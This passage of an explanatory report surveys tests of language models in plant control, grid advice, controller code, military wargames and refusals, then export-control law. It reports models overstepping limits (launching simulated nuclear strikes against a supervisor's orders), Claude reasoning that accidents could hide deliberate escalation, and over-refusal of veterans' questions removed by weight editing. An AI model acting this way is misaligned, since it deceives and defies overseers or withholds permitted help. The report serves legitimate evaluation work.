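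Some differences clearly reflect what a developer wanted. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese government's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An intelligence analyst who worked in both languages could get different accounts of the same event from the same model.

Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may take unexpected decisions also belongs in this group. Moonshot calls this "excessive proactiveness" and attributes it to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. The warning isn't limited to downloaded copies, so openness is not the cause. Proactiveness is useful in a programming assistant, which can try something and undo it. But if a dispatcher asks the model to "restore the eastern feeder" and two feeders fit the description, the model should ask which one. The written limits that Moonshot recommends may help, but the model can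 misread those too.

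## What tests show about models that help run power, water and industrial plant

The harm from a misread instruction depends on what lies between the model and the equipment. In a chemical plant, automatic controllers adjust valves and pumps to keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets. If a level drifts too far, an alarm alerts the operator. If it keeps drifting, an interlock, a separate protective circuit, automatically shuts down part of the plant. Power grids similarly have relays that disconnect faulty lines.

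Companies can use a language model to search manuals, summarise alarms, advise operators, write code for the controllers or operate the plant directly. People generally have fewer chances to catch a mistake in the later uses on this list. The tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly used exam questions and simulators, so they measure error rates rather than accident rates.

### Searching manuals and summarising alarms

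A search tool's mistake takes time to cause damage, which gives people a chance to catch it. Suppose a maintenance planner asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pump, and the model gives the figure for a different pump. The planner copies it into a work order, a technician follows it, and the seal leaks a month later. The planner could have checked the manual, and the technician might have noticed that the figure looked odd, but the mistake gets through if each assumes that the other has checked.

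American reactor operators have to pass an exam that tests some of the knowledge a model would need to help run a reactor. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave 14 past exams to Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. They ran it on one workstation with no network connection, as many nuclear plants would have to. Human candidates need 80 percent to pass. Gemma answered 52 percent of the 697 questions correctly and failed every exam.

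The researchers then fine-tuned it on 3,577 old exam questions, with explanations written by a hosted Google model, and let it search government handbooks. This version passed 8 of the 14 exam papers and answered just under 80 percent of the questions correctly. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the best way to divide the handbooks into passages, so a plant that fine-tunes its model should retest its search system.

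That is a big improvement for a model small enough to run on a desktop computer, but some exam questions were reworded versions of questions in the training data, which probably raised the score. The exam also covers only general engineering, not emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant, which are much of what staff would look up.

An error in an alarm summary takes effect sooner. One fault can set off many alarms, and the operator has to work out which alarm points to the original fault. If the model names the wrong cause, the operator may spend several minutes on the wrong equipment while the real fault gets worse. The interlocks still work and the full alarm list is available, but the summary saves time only if the operator stops reading that list.

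Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested a similar task on a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms. They created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each and asked for a ranked list of likely causes. OpenAI's small hosted model GPT-5 nano put a real fault first in 15 scenarios, the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, and a conventional program that matched symptoms to a catalogue in 14. Many of the errors involved faults that look alike at first, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads too low. All three systems had a real fault among their top three in every scenario, so an operator is much better off seeing three candidates than a single confident diagnosis.

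### Advising operators

Bad advice from a model can cause harm if even one operator accepts it. An operator who reroutes current badly around an overloaded power line can make other lines overload and disconnect in turn, possibly causing a blackout. GridOptions, an AI tool described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them choose. Engineers have also connected GPT-4o to a test rig for small nuclear reactors. In an example from *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an operator asks whether it is safe to raise the reactor's power. The operator can still refuse the advice or try it in a simulator, and protective equipment should act if the plan fails.

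Language models without tools are poor at the engineering behind such advice. For *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten models 200 questions about power systems, running the open models on their university's hardware. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models answered 39 percent of the questions correctly. The table gives the scores for six of them.

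| Model | All questions | Calculations | Network layout | Operating limits | False premises | Enough information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 73.5 | 60 | 70 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (hosted) | 61 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 55 | 55 | 32.5 | 25 | 80 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 39.5 | 35 | 20 | 17.5 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (open) | 35.5 | 22.5 | 35 | 12.5 | 50 | 57.5 |
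| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 21.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 27.5 | 40 |

Each category has only 40 questions, so a gap of a few points means little. But the larger Qwen model was far behind GPT-5.4 on operating limits, where a model had to find every overloaded line or abnormal voltage without reporting any that did not exist. A dispatcher would check for these problems before closing a breaker. The models also often answered when they should have said they lacked the data. They handled 41 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78 percent of the answerable ones in the same category.

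The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, and a utility would not have to use a model this way. When they gave GPT-5.4 a verified description of the network, its score on layout questions rose from 70 to 97.5 percent. They also asked it where to connect small generators to a local network. It found the best location in 20 percent of cases on its own, and in 70 percent when it could test its ideas in a power-flow program over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb using the same program reached 55 percent, though its wrong answers were much worse than GPT-5.4's. The rule took a fraction of a second, while GPT-5.4 typically took more than seven minutes. The researchers tried these aids only on GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much they would help an open model.

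The evidence on water is more limited. Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making*, connected several models to EPANET, the standard simulator for water networks, and gave them 69 requests. The models got 56 to 81 percent of the requests right overall, and more than 90 percent of the simpler ones. Engineers do this kind of work at a desk, and a wrong result would usually have to pass a design review before it affected anyone's water.

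### Writing controller code

A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, in a cycle called a scan. A mistake in the program can stay hidden for months until a particular combination of readings triggers it. Before then, a compiler can reject code that breaks the rules of the programming language, an engineer can review the program, and technicians can test it on the equipment. Interlocks give further protection unless the model that wrote the program also wrote their code.

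*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 programming tasks, comparing each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. GPT-5.5's programs compiled in 97 percent of tasks and behaved correctly in 84 percent. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model on a local server, were 80 and 70 percent. About one in eight of each model's compiled programs was faulty. The open model's extra failures were therefore mostly programs that would not compile, which waste an engineer's time but can't damage a plant.

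Qwen's success rate rose to 83 percent when it wrote five versions, repaired those that did not compile and chose one using its own tests. That nearly equals GPT-5.5's score from a single attempt, so extra computing time can make up for much of the difference between the models.

The researchers also classified 157 programs, written by five of the models, that ran but gave wrong outputs. The largest group, 27 percent, updated their outputs incorrectly, while 22 percent had errors in arithmetic or limits and 16 percent in timing or the order of operations. For example, GPT-4o wrote a program that was supposed to move a row of four on-off values along by one place. The program overwrote each value before copying it, so a single "off" spread through the row. A reset two scans later hid the mistake. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 programs.

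Programs can also give the expected commands and still fail because the machinery responds slowly. In an example from *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is a little slow, the lift goes up without the part. To catch such errors, the researchers ran generated programs in simulated factories, with 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions.

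GPT-5.5, a leading hosted model, completed 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. Its programs broke a safety rule in 65 percent of the hard runs that involved positioning machinery and 32 percent of those that involved handling parts.

Having a model check its own code is not a reliable safeguard either. One system Kim and colleagues tested used GPT-5.5 to write both a program and the properties it had to satisfy. The program waited for confirmation that a part had arrived before releasing it, but the part could not arrive until the machine released it. The properties contained the same error, so the program passed its check and then waited forever.

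### Operating the plant directly

When a model acts directly, its error becomes a command within seconds or minutes. The usual proposal is to let the model choose only from approved actions and have a separate program check each choice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a "constrained supervisory planner". The model suggests how to recover from a fault, but its suggestion reaches the plant only after the separate program approves it.

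Vyas and Mercangöz compared several kinds of checker on their simulated plant. The models could start spare pumps, open certain auxiliary valves and change the targets of the automatic controllers, but they had no control over the 11 interlocks. Without a model, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. The table shows how many ended in a shutdown with each model and checker.

| Model | No checker | Same model reviews the action | Simulation of the result | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
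|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (hosted) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (open) | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The models prevented most of the shutdowns, and the two larger open models did about as well as the hosted one. But much of this success came from starting a spare pump when the main one failed, which many plants can do with an ordinary automatic switch. The checkers made a clear difference only for Llama, the smallest model. In four pump failures, Llama did nothing without a checker, but with the fixed rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required a structured record of evidence and procedures for each action, and filling it in may have helped the model find the right command. Llama had two more shutdowns when asked to review its own actions, but each combination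 ran only once, so small differences could be luck.

Some interventions made matters worse. In an earlier version of the test, a drum that held liquid for the distillation column began to leak, and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which made the controller drain it faster. An interlock shut the plant down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes if the model had done nothing. In another run, the model kept reducing the feed and changing the pressure after a vent became restricted. Those changes eventually emptied the same drum and stopped the plant after the original fault was gone.

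Giving the models more information didn't reliably help. In follow-up trials, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini had the relevant readings but sometimes proposed pumping more liquid out of the draining drum.

All these errors ended in a shutdown because the interlocks worked. A shutdown costs money, but it is the safe outcome. An interlock can still fail to protect the plant if the equipment it controls is broken. In the simulation, an interlock could signal a vent to open fully, but that did not clear a blockage in it.

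### How often operators catch mistakes

Most of these uses rely on an operator to notice when the model is wrong. The best experiments on whether people notice such errors come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

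Explanations of a model's predictions may not help users much. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the prediction was badly wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent on the study's measure, even when the screen also highlighted data that contradicted the prediction.

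In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice when the AI leaves something out, and omissions are the main danger with an alarm summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a trial in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

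Suppose an assistant handles 200 alarms a day and seriously misreads 0.5 percent of them, or one a day. If operators catch 90 percent of these errors, about 37 a year get past them. If they catch 99 percent, three or four a year do. But if they do only as well as the very experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, about 200 a year get through. Interlocks would prevent some of the resulting damage, but only from hazards their designers planned for.

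The operator in this example sees 199 correct readings for every serious error, a far better record than the radiologists saw, and so has even more reason to stop checking. Catching 99 percent of the errors would mean checking nearly every alarm. At two minutes each, this would take almost seven hours a day, and the assistant would save little time. A utility could reduce the work by having operators check only the most important alarms, but then it would have to trust the assistant, or some other system, to identify them.

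### What the laboratory tasks leave out

The simulated chemical plant paused while the model chose each action. In one scenario, a pump failure led to a shutdown about seven minutes later. Mistral averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision when a simulation checked its actions, and in a separate test the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm the same kind of pump failure. At those speeds, a real plant would have shut down before the model acted. Qwen3 8B took about a minute without a checker, so faster hardware or a simpler check could solve this problem.

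The checker also had an unrealistic advantage, because its simulation was an exact copy of the plant. A real plant has worn valves, sensors that drift and drawings that may not show recent repairs. Kim and colleagues' simulated factories did not model contact forces, and nobody has compared the simulated machines' responses with measurements from real equipment. Other tests are even simpler. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) had its models hold a single reading at its target and used abstract faults instead of plant records. It suggests that plants first use such models as advisers in non-critical work. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) based its questions on the abstracts of 100 research papers, so it did not test whether models could run a treatment works.

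Some of these gaps can make the models look worse than they would in practice. An engineer would review controller code before installing it, and a utility could give its assistant the network data and calculation tools that models lacked in most of the tests.

The tests of grid questions, controller code and plant faults also did not include human operators, and the experiments on human judgement did not involve a plant. Combining the models' error rates with people's catch rates gives only a rough estimate of how many errors would go unnoticed, since operators may find some errors much easier to spot than others. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and AI together, including on cases where the AI performs badly. A utility with a training simulator could do this by giving its crews several weeks of correct alarm summaries with a few wrong ones mixed in, and counting how many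 of the wrong ones they catch.

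## What tests show about models in military planning and crises

A military headquarters can use AI to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, analyse intelligence, identify targets, draft plans and advise commanders in a crisis. Researchers have tested crisis advice much more than the other uses, probably because they can write a scenario without classified material. The public evidence on translation is mostly individual cases, such as the intercepted message in which a reference to a payment was mistranslated as "payload". For ChatBIT, the best-known open model for intelligence analysis, the evidence is little more than text-overlap scores.

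Target identification relies largely on image-recognition software rather than language models. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, uses such software to search drone images and video for possible targets. Tests of language models in simulated crises don't measure how often that software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher.

The US military is starting to bring language models into planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the relevant US contracts, including those for Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned to suggest courses of action, and Thunderforge, a system for drafting plans and testing them in wargames. Drinkall could only infer that Maven's newer planning tools use a language model. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that works for the US armed forces, describes adding language models to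 AFSIM, an established program that simulates weapons and battles. If the combined system produces a bad plan, the error could come from the language model or from AFSIM.

### The first wargames

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players decide what each side does. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran wargames in which one model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action −2 for easing tensions, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination.

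All five models escalated early on, and some escalation scores rose by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Llama-2-Chat, the only open model, had the lowest average there, 4.4 compared with 9.8 for GPT-4. But 2.6 percent of Llama's actions were violent and 0.2 percent were nuclear, while GPT-4 chose neither. The average score alone is a poor guide to which model is safer, because Llama took about a third as many actions as GPT-4, which kept its score down.

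The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear. No company sells a model like that for military use, but anyone with a model's weights can remove some of its safety training.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The experts worked in 48 teams to advise the US president, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all hosted models, simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose each action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets automatically.

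The models also responded oddly to their briefing. The president's orders were to protect American lives, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. Adding these orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the simulated teams did.

In another Taiwan game, reported in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, people, by contrast, kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. These two studies, both from 2024, are the only crisis experiments described here that directly compare AI with people. Their results conflict on which is more aggressive, and the models they used are long out of date.

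### Choosing targets

Drinkall adapted the eight-country game to study what models attack once fighting has begun. In each game, one model played all six countries in an air conflict, choosing their actions from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military bases, on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as ports, and on civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played 30 games.

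Meta's open Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian sites per game. Two hosted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, averaged 1.50 and 0.90. Llama struck at least one civilian site in two-thirds of its games, and Gemini in one-sixth. Each game involves 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns, so even Llama chose a civilian site less than 2 percent of the time. That is still far too often, because Drinkall counts every such strike as a breach of the laws of war.

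The difference in strike numbers between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's result was too close to both to distinguish it from either. Because the test included only one open model, we can't tell whether openness contributed to the difference. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the deaths from each type of civilian or dual-use strike. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have missed some of the most harmful choices.

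This experiment had no human players, and it labelled the refugee camp correctly. A planner using a real system is more likely to face a hospital mislabelled as a barracks, and the experiment does not show whether a model would detect the error.

### Advice that depends on who asks

CSIS, which had made the case for open models in defence, has also tested the advice they give. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) compared how forceful a response seven models, four of them open, recommended in foreign-policy scenarios. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, and the hosted Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most escalatory. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* then gave DeepSeek-V3 more than 400 crisis scenarios modelled on a database of real disputes. DeepSeek-V3 behaved much like those three models and was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude.

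Neither nationality nor openness explains this tendency well. CSIS draws attention to the similarity between two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen2, but an American open model and an American hosted one had the same tendency. All the models gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, so an analyst in London could get more aggressive advice than one in Moscow about the same situation.

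A larger test from August 2026 found a different pattern. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of CSIS and Scale AI. In half the scenarios, the models chose how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, with five options from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, shuffled the options, and asked every question five times.

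The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats much more often. Use and threats together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both open Chinese models. The average across the eight models was 31 percent when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States, the lowest of the nine countries.

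This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that models were more hawkish towards Washington, because the questions and models were different. But a correction for the old bias could make the new one worse. Some differences between countries may be sensible. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

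The models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again, as the table shows for the escalation scenarios.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (open) | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 37% | 27% |
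| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 25% | 42% |

Across all the models, the five answers matched for 43 percent of the prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row in only 44 percent of cases, so 43 percent is less bad than it sounds. The second column is more worrying, because an officer who asked DeepSeek once and got a recommendation for a nuclear threat would often have got something milder by asking again. The hosted models were steadier on average, but ERNIE was slightly steadier than two of them. Consistency does not prove good judgement, since Gemini was the steadiest model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

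In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five hosted models to write advice for the president in a Taiwan crisis, without a list of options. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves room for chance. A setting of zero would only hide how close the models came to giving other answers, and it wouldn't protect against changes in the prompt's wording. They scored each pair of answers from 0 for identical to about 1 for unrelated. Swapping in synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they treated anything above 0.25 as a real difference.

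All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one run to the next. For most of them, rewording the question at temperature zero, which minimizes randomness, could change the advice more than repeating the same question at the normal temperature did. Two staff officers who described the same crisis accurately but in slightly different words could therefore get different plans.

### Deadlines and accidents

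In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three hosted models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option an escalation score that the models could not see. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450, the score for the first use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

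GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches. A buyer who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it the most restrained of the three models.

Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, but a later experiment supports the finding. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games with four models. War ended 65 percent of the games in the basic version, 42.5 percent when the players could communicate, and all of them when the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. Game theory predicts something like this deadline effect, because nobody can retaliate after the last round, and players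 who expect this have a reason to strike sooner. The models may have been reasoning well about an artificial rule, but real crises also have deadlines, and a planner may type one into the prompt.

Payne's games also included technical failures, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. In one case, it had ordered battlefield nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets".

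The models sometimes tried to exploit their accidents. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, since the other side would see both as part of a plan. This runs against the purpose of the new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents. If a government asked such a model how to handle a malfunction, the model might advise keeping it quiet.

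### When a model refuses a legitimate request

A model can also fail a soldier by refusing to help. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions from US Army veterans. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that were likely to trigger a refusal, so the results overstate how often models would refuse in ordinary work. The researchers' company, EdgeRunner AI, builds military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable.

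DeepSeek's R1 answered the most questions, 67 percent, and Llama 4 Scout answered 54 percent. Of the hosted models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent and GPT-5.2 answered 4 percent. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b answered 3 percent, so a unit that chose it for an offline server would get little help with such questions. Nova 2 Lite, a hosted Amazon model, refused most often, at 98.2 percent. Refusals evidently depend much more on the developer's training than on whether the weights are public. The test measured only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right.

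Fine-tuning on military material did not stop the refusals. EdgeRunner's military version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b still answered only 3 percent of the questions. The researchers then edited its weights to suppress refusals, which an outside customer can't do with a hosted model. The table shows how the edit changed the model's scores on other tests.

| Questions answered | Military tests | General tests |
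|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (heaviest editing) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

A moderate edit therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but removing nearly all the refusals makes the model noticeably less accurate. The loss also varied by subject. For the version that answered 93 percent of the questions, accuracy fell 4 percent on cybersecurity and 24 percent on the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers found no clear pattern in its mistakes. Its reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so a user would have little warning of an error.

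A unit may be able to download a model that someone else has already edited. FitzGerald and colleagues tested a publicly available edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. It answered 96 percent of the questions, compared with 42 percent for the original, but its score on graduate-level science questions was 28 percent lower. A unit that chose this version because it answers more questions would also get less accurate answers about science.

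The researchers want developers to train military models without the safety examples that cause these refusals. An easier option is to start from a different model, since EdgeRunner's fine-tuned version of Mistral Small answered 64 percent without any editing. The researchers measured military and general knowledge but did not test whether either approach made a model more aggressive in a crisis. The raw GPT-4 result is a reason to test for this, although that model also lacked training to follow instructions.

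### How much the simulations can show

A fair criticism of these tests is that the crises are artificial. A commander can negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information, while most of the experiments offer a fixed list of options. Jensen and colleagues checked the effect of the list by adding "none of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. They also chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The original list had therefore made some models look less cooperative than they were. But most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option on the list, and models also gave unstable advice in the free-form Taiwan test, which used no list.

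A bigger problem is that Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some of the nuclear use may therefore have been good play, so the 95 percent figure is a poor estimate of what the same models would advise in a real crisis. Payne answers a different objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. Each model played both sides, and the models behaved very differently from one another with the same briefing. This is a good answer to that objection, but it doesn't address the reward for escalating.

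Others think better instructions could solve much of the problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that users can manage escalation and that the models hold great promise for uses such as suggesting ways to deter Russia after troop movements. Rivera and colleagues accept that different prompts could have made their models more or less aggressive. In the 2026 nuclear test, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points, while Llama's barely changed. Careful instructions may well help, but users can't write the whole prompt in advance, because it also includes incoming intelligence reports, which may be alarming.

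The experiments also mostly leave out the human chain of command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Payne notes that nobody proposes handing those decisions to a language model. The researchers reply that a model can still influence which options reach the person in charge. Rivera and colleagues add that people may come to approve its suggestions with little thought. The West Point cadets mentioned earlier rarely followed wrong advice, but they were not managing a crisis during a missile attack.

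Ordering a model to stop may not be enough if it can act by itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, including the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. This is a good reason not to give a model used as an adviser access to weapons.

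When a model is used only for advice, a single answer should not be treated as representative. A headquarters could ask each question 20 times, vary the wording and the order of the options, and show the commander how many answers favored each option. This would take little computing time. If some answers recommend a nuclear threat and others recommend waiting, the commander should know this before reading the arguments for either. Buyers should also test a model with and without deadlines, and in the role of their own country.

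None of these tests gives an error rate for a system in service. A crisis usually has no agreed right answer, and the recent tests didn't ask experts to answer the same questions. Systems in service also have their own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could make their advice better or worse. Jensen and colleagues want independent tests of the complete systems. Those tests should include the old versions of open models that armed forces have kept.

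## Which deployments export controls can reach

US export controls apply to transfers, so they cannot stop armed forces from running old versions of open models they have kept. Controls can still apply to chip shipments, exports of unpublished models, and help that American engineers give foreign armies. Whether controls prevent any errors depends on which of these transfers the law covers and what users do when one of them stops.

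### What the rules cover

The EAR apply to items that originate in the United States or are exported from it. They also apply to foreign products with more than a small share of American content, and to some made directly with American technology or equipment, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

Export controls do not cover software or technology once it is published. The government's online text of this exclusion, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, requires that it be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Software whose licence stops users from passing on copies might not qualify, but the common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow this.

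The exclusion has exceptions for encryption software, which stays under the rules unless its source code meets certain conditions, and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. There is no exception for model weights.

Suppose an American contractor fine-tunes Llama on old switching orders and sells the result to a grid company in Finland. The original Llama file is public, so it needs no licence. The contractor's version is unpublished, so the EAR cover its export. But the control list currently has no entry for model weights, and Finland is a friendly country, so the contractor would ordinarily need no licence for it either.

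Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". The rule doesn't cover releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It is unclear whether model weights are most like technology, source code or object code. People can't read them, which makes them look like object code, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in Harvard Law Review quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calling them "the actual technology item itself". The answer matters to American companies whose foreign engineers work on unpublished models.

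Other rules depend on the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for certain items if the exporter knows they are for military use in countries such as China. It covers only items subject to the EAR, so it doesn't apply to published weights.

The rule on help from Americans, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, goes further because it applies even to items outside the EAR. Americans need a licence to perform any service that they know may benefit Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and BIS's default is to refuse. An American in Singapore who sent Chinese military intelligence a copy of Llama would apparently need a licence, even though the recipient could download the same file for free.

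This rule restricts help to military intelligence services, but not to armies in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to other military users, but as of August 2026 the regulation still named only military intelligence. An American consultant who helped a Chinese military supply unit run Llama probably would not break this rule, though they might break others.

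### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025, BIS added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to its control list. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, but BIS would have waived it for companies from a group of friendly countries, under certain conditions, and presumed refusal for most others.

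A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixteenth of the threshold. BIS did not believe any existing model had reached the threshold.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have been exempt. Exempting them makes some sense, since restricting a model achieves little if a rival can download its equal. But operations are a crude measure of ability, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing.

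The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on certain American chips. This could have brought some Chinese models under American law, but the exemption for published weights applied to them too, so a Chinese power company or an American water utility could have downloaded the same open models as before.

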